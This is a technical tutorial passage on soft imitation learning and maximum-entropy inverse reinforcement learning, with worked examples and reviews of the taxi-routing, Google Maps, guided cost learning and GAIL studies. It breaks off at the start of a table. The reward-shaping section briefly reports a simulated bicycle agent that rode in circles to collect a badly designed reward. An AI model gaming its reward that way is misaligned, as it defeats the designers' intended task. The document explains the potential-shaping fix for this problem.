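# Soft imitation learning and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

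## Imitation, reward and entropy: the background

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from an expert's demonstrations, without a reward signal to score its attempts. Soft imitation learning is a family of these methods that treat the expert, the learner or both as an agent that maximises reward plus an entropy bonus. Entropy is the standard measure of how unpredictable a choice is, so the bonus favours acting unpredictably. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (Watson, Huang and Heess, 2023) uses "soft" as shorthand for "entropy-regularised", and its code gives that label to the paper's own method, IQ-Learn and proximal point imitation learning because they share a structure. The description also fits older methods, beginning with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour by assuming that the expert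 receives such a bonus.

The bonus lets an observer infer from an agent's behaviour how much better one action is than another. An agent without the bonus takes the best action every time, so its choices show only which action is best. The bonus makes the agent take worse actions too, less often the worse they are, so the observer can work out the differences from how often the agent takes each action.

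### The decision problem

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting distribution over states, and transition probabilities P(s'|s,a) for reaching state s' after action a in state s. It also has a reward r(s,a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, require either γ below 1 or a task with a last step, so a task that is sure to end needs no discounting. An imitation learner works in the same kind of process but has demonstrations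 instead of r.

A problem with two states, the junction, shows most of the ideas. The agent starts at A. "Stop" ends the episode with reward 1. "Go" gives no reward and leads to B, where "left" and "right" each end the episode with reward 1. There is no discounting (γ = 1). Each of the three paths has a total reward of 1, so every policy is optimal if reward is the only objective.

One more definition describes a policy by where it goes. The occupancy measure of π is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair:

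ρ(s,a) = π(a|s) Σ γ^t P(s_t = s | π), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Watson and colleagues use the sum unscaled, while Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, multiply it by 1 − γ so that the entries add up to one. Without discounting, only the unscaled form makes sense, and it is then the expected number of visits. An agent that tosses a fair coin at both states of the junction has occupancy 1/2 on "stop", 1/2 on "go", and 1/4 each on "left" and "right". Multiplying each entry by its reward and adding up the results gives the expected return, here 1. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected return under any reward, which is why several imitation methods try to match the expert's occupancy and leave the reward aside.

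### Copying the expert, and drifting

Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to imitate an expert. It treats the demonstrations as labelled examples, with the state as input and the expert's action as label, and fits a policy by supervised learning. For a policy that outputs probabilities, the usual loss is the negative log-likelihood, −Σ log π(a|s), over the demonstrated pairs. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) credits the approach with simplicity and broad applicability, which makes sense because it needs no model of the environment and no access to it.

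The clone fits the expert well in the states the expert visited, but it has to act in the states its own actions lead to. Suppose the expert at the junction always stops. The demonstrations then contain no data from B. A clone that has learned to stop 99% of the time will arrive at B in one run out of a hundred, and its behaviour there depends on whatever policy the fitting procedure happened to produce for a state without data. This is harmless at the junction because both exits give a reward, but on a road the counterpart of B is the verge, where such behaviour could be dangerous.

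Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the length of the task. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states that if a clone errs with probability ε on the expert's states, and the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, then its total loss over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. This is because the clone has T occasions for a first mistake, each with probability of about ε, and after that mistake it may be in a state unlike any in its data and incur the maximum loss at every remaining step. Errors can compound in this way, as shown by an example from Kääriäinen, cited by Ross and colleagues, in which a predictor takes its own previous output as input. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the average number of errors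 would be 0.1 if they did not compound, but Kääriäinen's formula gives about 4.7, compared with the bound of 10.

As a remedy, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, which repeatedly runs the current policy, asks the expert for the right action in each state the policy reached, adds the answers to the dataset and refits the policy. If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, the performance gap between the learner and the expert grows only in proportion to T.

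Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, later found that cloning can avoid the quadratic penalty. They assume the log-likelihood loss, a deterministic expert, a set of candidate policies that includes the expert's, and one set of parameters for all time steps. Under these assumptions, the number of demonstrations needs to grow only linearly with the length of the task, and not at all if the total reward has a fixed ceiling. In their experiments on a simulated walker and an Atari game, the clone's shortfall relative to the expert did not grow with task length. But they also proved that with a stochastic expert, the quadratic dependence returns in the worst case unless something like the recovery condition holds. This result applies to soft imitation because an entropy bonus makes the expert stochastic.

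The problem is worse with continuous actions, such as steering angles or motor torques. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that a clone's error in use can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. The result holds even when the dynamics damp out disturbances on their own, provided the clone is a smooth function of the state, with or without noise of a fixed size. It applies to every algorithm that learns such a clone from the expert's data alone, including inverse reinforcement learning. Policies that commit to several actions at a time or sample actions from a diffusion model can avoid this exponential growth, as can policies trained on demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states.

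The standard argument for inferring a reward, which Garg and colleagues also make, is that cloning leaves the dynamics unused, while a reward lets the learner take consequences into account and recover from states the expert never showed. To do this, the learner also needs practice in the environment, other recorded experience, or a model of the dynamics. Larger models have not removed the need for such a remedy. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (Scherer, Watson and colleagues, 2026) still counts covariate shift, the mismatch between training states and visited states, as a fundamental limitation of any cloned policy, including the largest robot models. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that low imitation error does not guarantee success in use.

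### Adding the entropy bonus

In an ordinary MDP one action is generically the best in each state, and the optimal policy takes it every time. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out how awkward this is for anyone who wants to explain real behaviour, which is nearly always mixed. Adding entropy to the objective makes the optimal policy mixed as well. The agent now maximises the expected discounted sum of

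r(s,a) + α H(π(·|s)), where H(π(·|s)) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), summed over actions.

The temperature α sets the price of unpredictability. The solution takes a few lines. Write V(s) for the most that the agent can expect from state s onwards, reward and bonus together, and Q(s,a) for what it can expect after choosing a, leaving out the bonus for the choice just made:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')]

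In state s the agent has to pick the probabilities π(a|s) that maximise Σ π(a|s) [Q(s,a) − α log π(a|s)]. Now define two quantities, which will turn out to be the answer:

V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α)

π_soft(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α)

The definition of V makes the probabilities in π_soft add up to one. Rearranging the second line gives Q(s,a) = V(s) + α log π_soft(a|s), and putting this into the sum turns it into

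V(s) − α Σ π(a|s) log(π(a|s)/π_soft(a|s)).

The remaining sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π_soft, which measures how far apart the two distributions are. It is never negative and is zero only when they are equal, so the agent does best by following π_soft, which achieves the value V(s). The equations for Q and V together are called the soft Bellman equation, Q and V are the soft value functions, and π_soft is the soft-optimal policy. If the task has a last step, we can solve the equations backwards from there. With discounting, the equations have a unique solution, and repeated substitution converges to it.

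V is a smoothed maximum of the Q-values. With n actions, it lies between the largest Q and the largest Q plus α log n. As α shrinks towards zero, V approaches the ordinary maximum and the policy becomes greedy. As α grows, rewards matter less, and the policy approaches the one that collects the most entropy over the whole task. That policy need not choose uniformly in each state, since an action that leads to further choices also leads to further entropy bonuses. Econometricians reached the same formulas in a different way. Rawat and Rust show that they are the logit choice probabilities of dynamic discrete choice models, in which the agent chooses deterministically but responds to influences that the observer cannot see.

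Suppose α = 1 at the junction. Both exits from B give a reward of 1, so V(B) = log(e + e) = 1 + log 2 = 1.693. Going from A gives no immediate reward and leads to B, so Q(A,go) = 1.693, while Q(A,stop) = 1. Then V(A) = log(e + 2e) = 1 + log 3 = 2.099, and π(go|A) = exp(1.693 − 2.099) = 2/3.

| State and action | Reward | Soft Q | Soft-optimal probability | Boltzmann-rational probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
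| A, stop | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| A, go | 0 | 1.693 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| B, left | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B, right | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each of the three paths has probability 1/3. The agent goes more often than it stops, even though going earns no more reward, because going leads to a second choice that adds its own entropy bonus. V(A) is the sum of the expected reward, 1, and the entropy of a uniform draw among three paths, log 3 ≈ 1.099.

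The last column of the table shows the Boltzmann-rational policy, which is easy to confuse with the soft-optimal policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the two. The Boltzmann-rational policy uses the same exponential formula, but applies it to the ordinary optimal Q-function. A Boltzmann-rational agent therefore randomises its current action but plans as if it will act optimally afterwards. At A, it values both options at 1, so it chooses each with probability 1/2.

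Temperature doesn't affect the policy at the junction, because all the paths have the same total reward. It does affect the policy if the reward for stopping is raised to 2. The agent then stops with probability 0.58 at α = 1 and above 0.999 at α = 0.1.

### A prior policy in place of plain entropy

An entropy bonus pays for unpredictability of any kind. A designer may prefer a pull towards some particular behaviour, for instance that of a policy trained earlier. Watson and colleagues therefore work with a penalty, α times the KL divergence of π from a prior policy p. The derivation goes through as before, with p carried along:

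V(s) = α log Σ p(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/α)

π(a|s) = p(a|s) exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α)

The second line has the shape of Bayes' rule, in that the agent reweights its prior by how good each action is. (For continuous actions an integral replaces the sum.)

With a uniform prior over n actions, the penalty and the entropy bonus differ by a constant, α log n per step. In an endless task with the same number of actions everywhere, this shifts all values equally without changing the policy, so the literature often treats the two forms as equivalent. They can give different policies in tasks that can end early. At the junction, the constant subtracts log 2 for every decision, and going involves two decisions. V(B) and Q(A,go) both drop to 1, and the probability of going falls from 2/3 to 1/2, which matches the prior because every path has the same reward.

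### Changes to the reward that leave the policy alone

People who train agents often add intermediate rewards to guide them, and this can backfire. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a simulated bicycle that Randløv and Alstrøm trained in 1998. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward on the half of each lap that led towards the goal.

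Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the kind of addition that is safe. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add the discounted change in potential to each step:

r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

This is potential shaping, and the theorem states that r and r' have the same optimal policies. Without discounting, the bicycle loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out, so riding in a circle earns nothing extra. In tasks that end, Φ has to be zero at the terminal states; otherwise the agent could gain by ending in one place rather than another. Klassen presents the proof by subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation, which gives the Bellman equation for r', with solution Q(s,a) − Φ(s). This shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

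Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the dynamics, any other change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive constant, can make the agent's policy suboptimal in some environment.

Shaping also leaves a soft agent's policy unchanged. Subtracting Φ(s) from every Q(s,a) lowers V(s) by Φ(s) too, so Q − V, which determines the policy, stays the same. Skalse and colleagues include this result in a more general theorem. Rescaling the rewards, however, can change the policy. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the policy as halving the temperature, which usually makes the agent more predictable.

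For example, give the junction B a potential of 1 and every other state a potential of 0. "Go" now pays 1, and "left" and "right" pay nothing. V(B) falls from 1.693 to 0.693, Q(A,go) is still 1.693, and the agent still takes each path a third of the time. An observer could never tell the two rewards apart from the agent's behavior.

### From behaviour back to values

Taking logarithms of the soft-optimal policy gives

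log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s))/α

and this line can be read from right to left or from left to right. Planning goes from values to behaviour. An imitation learner starts with the behaviour, and if the expert is soft-optimal, the frequencies of its actions measure how much more one action is worth to it than another.

Suppose an observer knows only that the expert at the junction goes in two runs out of three, and that α = 1. Without seeing any reward, the observer can calculate the gap between Q(A,go) and Q(A,stop) as log(2/3) − log(1/3) = log 2 = 0.693. The level V(A) cancels in the subtraction, so once α is known, the frequencies determine differences in value between actions in the same state. How to interpret the gap depends on the model of the expert. Someone who assumed the expert was Boltzmann-rational would interpret the same 0.693 as extra reward for going, although going earns no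 extra reward.

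## Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

An observer can work out value gaps from action frequencies only if there are enough demonstrations in each state to measure those frequencies. That is feasible at a two-state junction but not on a city's road network, where each trip passes through a tiny fraction of the states. A common solution is to assume that the reward depends on a short list of features that many states share. The observer can then apply what it learns about motorways in one suburb to motorways in another.

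### Matching the expert's feature counts

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took driving as their example. A driver trades off speed, following distance, choice of lane and much else, and the two authors, who could both drive competently, did not think they could write down the weights. They assumed that some set of weights exists, so that r(s,a) = w·φ(s,a), where φ lists the features and w their unknown weights. The expected return of a policy is then w·μ(π), where

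μ(π) = E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t,a_t)]

is the policy's expected discounted total of each feature. A learner whose totals equal the expert's earns the same return as the expert, whatever w is. If the two vectors are no more than ε apart, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, the returns differ by at most ε.

The algorithm looks for such a learner by guessing rewards. In each round it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the optimal policy for those weights, and adds that policy to the collection. It stops when the margin falls below ε. The designer can then pick a policy by hand or mix several, drawing one at random at the start of each run and following it to the end. Abbeel and Ng proved that the algorithm stops after a limited number of rounds and that the number of demonstrations it needs grows only slightly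 faster than the number of features. They also noted that the algorithm may not find the expert's reward, since the guarantee depends only on the feature totals.

At the junction, many different policies can match the expert's feature counts. Suppose the only feature records whether the agent stops, and the expert stops in half of its runs. A learner can match that by tossing a coin at A, whether it then always turns left at B, always turns right, or does anything else there. The reward is not uniquely determined either, because a weight of zero makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that earlier work offered no principled way to choose among these policies and rewards.

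### The most random behaviour that fits

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning chooses the distribution over paths that has the highest entropy among those that match the expert's feature counts. Any other choice would favour some paths over others without a basis in those counts. Gleave and Toyer also mention a game-theoretic justification, which is that the maximum-entropy choice has the smallest expected log loss if an adversary can pick the true distribution from all those consistent with the data.

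In an environment without randomness, the derivation is short. Write f(ζ) for the feature counts along a path ζ and f_E for the expert's average counts. The problem is to choose probabilities P(ζ) that maximise

−Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), subject to Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f_E and Σ P(ζ) = 1.

The standard method attaches a multiplier to each constraint, here a vector θ for the feature counts and a number λ for the total probability, and adds the constraints to the objective:

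−Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ) + θ·(Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) − f_E) + λ(Σ P(ζ) − 1)

Setting the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero gives −log P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f(ζ) + λ = 0, and hence

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f(ζ)).

The multipliers began as a device for enforcing the constraints, but in the solution they act as reward weights. If each feature pays its entry in θ, then θ·f(ζ) is the total reward of the path, and a path becomes exponentially more likely as its reward rises. A soft-optimal agent with α = 1 behaves in just this way when the environment is deterministic, which is why the agent at the junction took its three equally rewarded paths a third of the time each. (Setting α = 1 only fixes the scale of the rewards.)

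It remains to find θ. Putting the solution back into the expression above leaves a function of θ alone, called the dual:

g(θ) = log Z(θ) − θ·f_E

The average log-probability that the model gives to the expert's paths is θ·f_E − log Z(θ), the same expression with its sign reversed. Minimising the dual therefore means choosing the reward weights that make the demonstrations most likely. The gradient of the log-likelihood is

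f_E − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ),

the expert's feature counts minus the model's. If the expert spends more time on motorways than the model does, the weight on motorways goes up, and the adjustments stop when the counts agree. The log-likelihood has no local peaks to get stuck on, so small enough steps uphill lead to the best weights.

The model stops at the junction with probability exp(θ)/(exp(θ) + 2), because the other two paths each have a reward of zero. Setting θ = log 2 ≈ 0.693 makes this probability 1/2, which matches the expert who stops there half the time. The fitted model turns left and right equally often at B, since no feature distinguishes the two exits.

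If the expert always stopped, θ would grow without limit, because no finite weight makes the probability of stopping equal to 1. A penalty on large weights prevents this. Ziebart and colleagues cite a result that penalizing the absolute values of the weights is equivalent to allowing for some uncertainty in the measured feature counts.

### Two passes and an update

The gradient contains a sum over all paths, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the length of the task. Dynamic programming computes this sum without listing every path. Each round of the algorithm has three stages.

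The backward pass computes the reward r(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a) from the current weights θ, then solves the soft Bellman equation backward from the end of the task. This gives V, Q and the soft-optimal policy π.

The forward pass works out where that policy goes. It starts with the distribution D_0 over starting states and repeatedly applies

D_{t+1}(s') = Σ D_t(s) π(a|s) P(s'|s,a), summed over s and a.

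The policy's occupancy measure is the sum of the visits, discounted if the task has a discount factor. Multiplying it by the features gives the model's feature counts. The last stage moves θ a small step in the direction of the expert's feature counts minus the model's.

At the junction, starting from θ = 0, the backward pass gives V(B) = log 2 and V(A) = log 3, so the policy chooses "go" with probability 2/3. The forward pass then gives an expected 2/3 of a visit to B and an expected count of 1/3 for "stop". The expert's count for "stop" is 1/2, so the gradient is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. With a step size of 1, θ becomes 0.167 and the probability of stopping rises to 0.371. Further rounds bring that probability to 1/2.

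Each update thus requires solving a complete planning problem. Rawat and Rust estimate that one sweep of the ordinary Bellman equation takes about |A||S|² operations, for |A| actions and |S| states, unless the problem has structure to exploit. The soft version has the same form. If the state consists of continuous quantities, such as the joint angles of a robot arm, the size of a grid over them grows exponentially with the number of quantities. The algorithm also needs the transition probabilities, the features and the point at which the task ends.

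The model can also fail on undiscounted tasks that contain loops. For example, suppose a driver can circle a roundabout in either of two lanes on each lap, with a reward of −0.5 per lap. There are 2^n ways to drive n laps, each with weight exp(−0.5n), so their combined weight is about 1.21^n, which grows with n. Z is then infinite and the model has no valid distribution, even though every lap has a negative reward. With a reward of −1 per lap, the combined weight is about 0.74^n and the sum converges. Ziebart and colleagues noted this problem and added that the reward weights that maximise entropy must give a finite sum if the demonstrations all end after finitely many steps.

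The likelihood view also allows rewards that are not weighted sums of features. One can replace θ·φ with a neural network r_θ(s,a) and use the gradient of r_θ in place of the feature vector. Gleave and Toyer remark that the feature-matching argument then no longer applies, but that the method still seems to work well in practice.

### When outcomes depend on luck

So far each action has had a single, certain result. For environments with chance, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied the weight of each path by the probabilities of its transitions:

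P(ζ) ∝ exp(θ·f(ζ)) Π P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)

They offered this formula as an approximation for cases where randomness in the transitions has little effect on behaviour. In other cases, it makes the agent take too much risk.

Suppose an agent makes a single decision with α = 1. A safe action gives a reward of 0, and a risky one gives +1 or −1 with equal probability, so both have an expected reward of 0.

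| Path | Weight in the trajectory version | Probability, trajectory version | Probability, causal version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.393 | 0.500 |
| Risky, wins | e/2 = 1.359 | 0.534 | 0.250 |
| Risky, loses | 1/(2e) = 0.184 | 0.072 | 0.250 |

The trajectory version gives the risky action a probability of 0.607. It also implies that 88% of gambles win, although the coin is fair, because the exponential weighting favours good outcomes as well as good actions, as if the agent could influence the coin. If an expert took each action half the time, an observer using this model would misread that behaviour. An observer who knew the payoffs and fitted one extra weight for choosing the risky action would get −0.434 and wrongly conclude that the expert dislikes gambling.

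Gleave and Toyer give a more dangerous case, adapted from Ziebart's thesis. A long, certain route leads to a reward of 1, while a shortcut leads to the same reward half the time and to −100 otherwise. Without discounting, the trajectory version takes the shortcut with probability 1/3, because the shortcut's losing path has almost no weight but its winning path has half the weight of the safe route. The shortcut's expected return is −49.5, so a soft-optimal agent would almost never take it.

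Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, introduced the remedy. The learner now chooses a policy and leaves the environment's probabilities alone. It maximises the causal entropy, which is the discounted sum of the entropies of its action choices, each given the state at that moment:

Σ γ^t H(A_t|S_t)

Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of a whole trajectory equals this sum plus the entropy of the transitions, which causal entropy leaves out. A policy that maximises reward plus trajectory entropy would therefore receive a bonus of log 2 for the coin toss and gamble two times in three.

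The Lagrangian is now the causal entropy plus θ·(μ(π) − μ_E), where μ_E holds the expert's totals. For fixed θ the last part is a constant, and what remains is the expected reward under the weights θ plus an entropy bonus with α = 1. The best policy is therefore the soft-optimal one. The difference from the 2008 version lies in one line of the backward pass:

Trajectory version: Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + log E[exp V(s')]

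Causal version: Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s')]

The first expression is never smaller than the second. The two are equal in a deterministic environment, and the gap widens as the outcomes become more varied. For the gamble, the risky action has a value of 0.434 under the first expression and 0 under the second.

The dual is again a likelihood. If all demonstrations start in state s_0, their expected log-likelihood is, up to a constant, the expert's expected reward under θ minus V(s_0), so V(s_0) takes the place of log Z. The derivation assumes that transitions in the demonstrations occur exactly as often as their probabilities imply, which is nearly true of a large dataset but may not be true of a small one.

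### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Road navigation is nearly deterministic, since a driver who turns left ends up on the road to the left. Ziebart and colleagues tested the 2008 method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, collected over 12 weeks and covering more than 100,000 miles. Their model of the road network had over 300,000 states (road segments) and 900,000 actions (possible transitions at intersections). They divided the records into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained the model on one fifth of the remaining trips and tested it on the other 7,403.

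The reward had 22 features, which counted miles by road type, speed and number of lanes, and turns by type. Each trip had its own destination, where the reward stopped accumulating, but all trips shared one set of weights. To save time and limit loops, the researchers fitted the model over a fixed class of reasonably good paths instead of all possible ones.

Given the start and destination of a withheld trip, each model had to predict the route.

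| Model | Distance shared with the driver's route | Routes at least 90% matched | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Boltzmann-rational, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Boltzmann-rational, cheapest path | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum margin planning looks for weights under which the demonstrated route beats every alternative by a margin. Ziebart and colleagues explain the weakness of the Boltzmann-rational model with a small map built like the junction. On this map, the model gives a higher probability to the one route that does not share its first stretch with another. On a real map, it would penalise a route merely for passing through places with many choices.

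The maximum-entropy model's lead is statistically significant on all the measures, but its size varies. It shares only about one percentage point more distance with the real routes than the better Boltzmann-rational variant. The gap in log-probability is more substantial and means that the model gives a typical path almost three times the probability. (The paper's text describes these as training paths and the table's caption as withheld ones.)

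Because the model assigns a probability to every route, it can also be used to predict a driver's destination from the trip so far. By Bayes' rule, a destination becomes more probable if the driver has been approaching it efficiently. In one example with five possible destinations, a westward start practically rules out the three in the east. A companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), applied the approach to predicting the driver's next turn as well as routes and destinations.

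### Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2024) addresses the same problem on a worldwide road network. As of August 2026, Rawat and Rust knew of no larger published real-world application of IRL. The road graph has 200 million states. The training set contains 110 million trips by users who had navigation switched on, and the evaluation set contains another 10 million trips from different dates within the same two weeks.

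A reward function is more practical than a policy here because it needs only one number per road segment or turn, whereas a policy would have to specify a turn at every intersection for every possible destination. Google can calculate the rewards in advance and then use a fast search to find the best path.

The exact backward pass took a lot of computation and was sometimes unstable. When rewards came close to zero during training, the loss jumped, for the same reason that Z is infinite on the roundabout when laps carry little penalty. Barnes and colleagues split the map into regions with separate models, compressed the graph, and initialized the backward pass from the best path to the destination. They also introduced receding horizon inverse planning (RHIP), which makes soft, random choices for the first H steps and then follows the single best path. An unlimited H gives maximum-entropy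 IRL, H = 1 gives the Boltzmann-rational model, and H = 0 gives maximum margin planning. In their tests, H = 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum-entropy IRL. They suggest that people may plan in a similar way, weighing many options nearby and approximating farther away.

The comparison covered nine metropolitan areas and three reward models with increasing numbers of parameters: a linear function of road features, a small neural network, and a version with a separate parameter for every road segment. The table gives the share of driving routes that each combination of method and reward model predicted exactly. The baseline, which used estimated travel time with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns, scored 42.7%.

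| Method | Linear | Neural network | One parameter per segment | Network plus segment parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 42.4% | 42.4% | 48.5% | 46.8% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 45.2% | 46.2% | 49.0% | 49.9% |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2% | 45.4% | 49.2% | 50.1% |
| RHIP | 45.5% | 46.3% | 49.3% | 50.3% |

The choice of reward matters far more than the choice among the three probabilistic methods. With maximum-entropy IRL, replacing the linear reward with the largest one adds almost five percentage points, while the three methods are within half a point of each other in the last column. RHIP's lead over the runner-up has a p-value of 0.051 for driving and 0.122 for two-wheelers such as scooters. The paper calls these gains significant, but both p-values are above the usual threshold of 0.05.

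The final worldwide model had 360 million parameters and took 1.4 GPU-years to train. It raised exact matches for driving from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative improvement of 15.9%. The 24.1% improvement reported for two-wheelers comes from the smaller experiment, because there were no worldwide data for them.

Some of the rewards the largest model learned have little to do with drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is always open, and the baseline sent drivers on a long detour. The model learned a large positive reward for the gated segment. This reward improves the directions by correcting an error in the map, but it isn't evidence that drivers like passing the gate. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their reward will include some terms that do not reflect what users want.

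### Sampling in place of exact passes

Both road studies had a complete map, but the designers of a robot arm that handles unfamiliar dishes cannot list its states and may not know how the objects will move. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) replaced the exact passes with samples from the robot's own attempts.

They work with a cost c, the negative of the reward, so that a path has probability exp(−c(ζ))/Z. The troublesome part is Z, and importance sampling can estimate it. Draw M paths from some distribution q that is easy to sample, and average their weights after correcting for how likely q was to produce each one:

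Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(−c(ζ_j))/q(ζ_j)

The gradient is derived in the same way. Following it lowers the cost of demonstrated paths and raises the cost of each sampled path in proportion to its corrected weight.

How well this works depends on q. At the junction with its original rewards, each path has weight e, and Z is 3e = 8.15. If q gives the two actions at each state equal probability, a sample that stops contributes e/(1/2) = 5.44 and any other sample contributes e/(1/4) = 10.87. The estimate is right on average, but each sample is off by a third. If q takes each path a third of the time, every sample gives exactly 8.15. The ideal q is thus the model's distribution over paths, which in a deterministic environment is the distribution produced by the soft-optimal policy. With long paths and a poor q, nearly all the samples may miss the paths that contribute most to Z.

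Earlier sampling methods used a fixed q, either uniform or close to the demonstrations. Finn and colleagues instead improve q during training. In each round, the robot runs its current controller, the algorithm updates the cost using all the samples collected so far, and a step of reinforcement learning improves the controller under the new cost. As the controller improves, its samples give better estimates of Z, which lead to a better cost. The algorithm doesn't have to solve the planning problem from scratch for every update, because a partly trained controller can serve as q as long as the importance weights correct for its difference from a fully trained one.

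This made it possible to use a neural network for the cost, without hand-designed features, and to train on a real robot. One task, learned from human demonstrations, was placing a dish gently in a plate rack. Finn and colleagues report that the method outperformed earlier ones on simulated benchmarks. With small batches, they had to add the demonstrations to the samples, since otherwise the algorithm could lower its loss without limit by giving very low costs to regions that no sample had reached. They also added two penalties to constrain the flexible cost function.

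Guided cost learning returns both a cost function and a controller, and the controller may be more dependable. Finn and colleagues say that on complex tasks with few demonstrations, the learned cost may not be good everywhere, but the controller trained alongside it can still perform the task. The method uses the trajectory version of the model, which Gleave and Toyer consider well founded only for deterministic dynamics, so in principle it has the risk-seeking bias described above. Later adversarial methods still alternated between updating the reward and the policy, but replaced the importance weights with a classifier.

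## Matching the expert's state-action distribution: GAIL and AIRL

Guided cost learning fits a cost and trains a controller on it, although the controller may be the more useful of the two. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) asked why an imitator should learn a cost at all if the aim is only to act like the expert. They showed that the policy produced by running maximum-entropy IRL and then training an agent on the learned cost also solves a simpler problem in which the cost does not appear.

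### A game between a reward and a policy

Maximum causal entropy IRL can be written as a game. One side chooses a policy π that earns as much reward and entropy as possible. The other side chooses a reward r under which the expert compares well with that policy:

min over r of { ψ(r) + max over π of [ Σ ρ_π r + H(π) ] − Σ ρ_E r }

Here ρ_π and ρ_E are the occupancy measures of the learner and the expert, the sums run over state-action pairs, H(π) is the causal entropy, and α = 1. The reward can be any function of state and action, so a finite set of demonstrations would be easy to overfit. The convex function ψ is a penalty that guards against this. (Ho and Ermon write the game with costs, which reverses the signs.)

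The next step is to treat the occupancy measure as the thing the learner chooses. This loses nothing, because each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, π(a|s) = ρ(s,a) / Σ ρ(s,a'), summed over a'. The expected reward is linear in ρ, the entropy is strictly concave in ρ, and the possible occupancy measures form a convex set. Under these conditions the order of "min" and "max" makes no difference, so we can let the reward move last:

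max over π of { H(π) − max over r of [ Σ (ρ_E − ρ_π) r − ψ(r) ] }

The inner maximum is the definition of the convex conjugate of ψ, written ψ*, at the point ρ_E − ρ_π. Reversing the sign of the whole expression gives Ho and Ermon's result. IRL followed by reinforcement learning produces the policy that minimises

ψ*(ρ_E − ρ_π) − H(π),

which is a measure of the mismatch between the two occupancy measures, less the learner's entropy. IQ-Learn, the subject of the next section, starts from the same game.

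The reward has the same role as the multipliers θ in the feature-matching problem. It is adjusted to make the learner's state-action visits match the expert's. The older algorithms adjust the reward slowly and solve a full planning problem after each adjustment. Ho and Ermon's formula suggests learning the policy directly.

### How the penalty fixes the distance

The quadratic penalty ψ(r) = ½ Σ r² illustrates the formula. The expression Σ x r − ½ Σ r² is largest at r = x, so ψ*(x) = ½ Σ x². The learner then minimises half the squared difference between the occupancy measures, minus entropy, and the reward for each state-action pair is ρ_E − ρ_π. Suppose the expert at the junction is soft-optimal and the learner tosses a coin at both states. The expert's occupancy is 1/3 on "stop" and 2/3 on "go", while the learner's is 1/2 on each. The reward is therefore −1/6 for stopping and +1/6 for going,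 which pushes the learner to go more often, as the expert does.

Other penalties lead to other methods:

| Penalty on the reward | Resulting measure of mismatch | Method |
|---|---|---|
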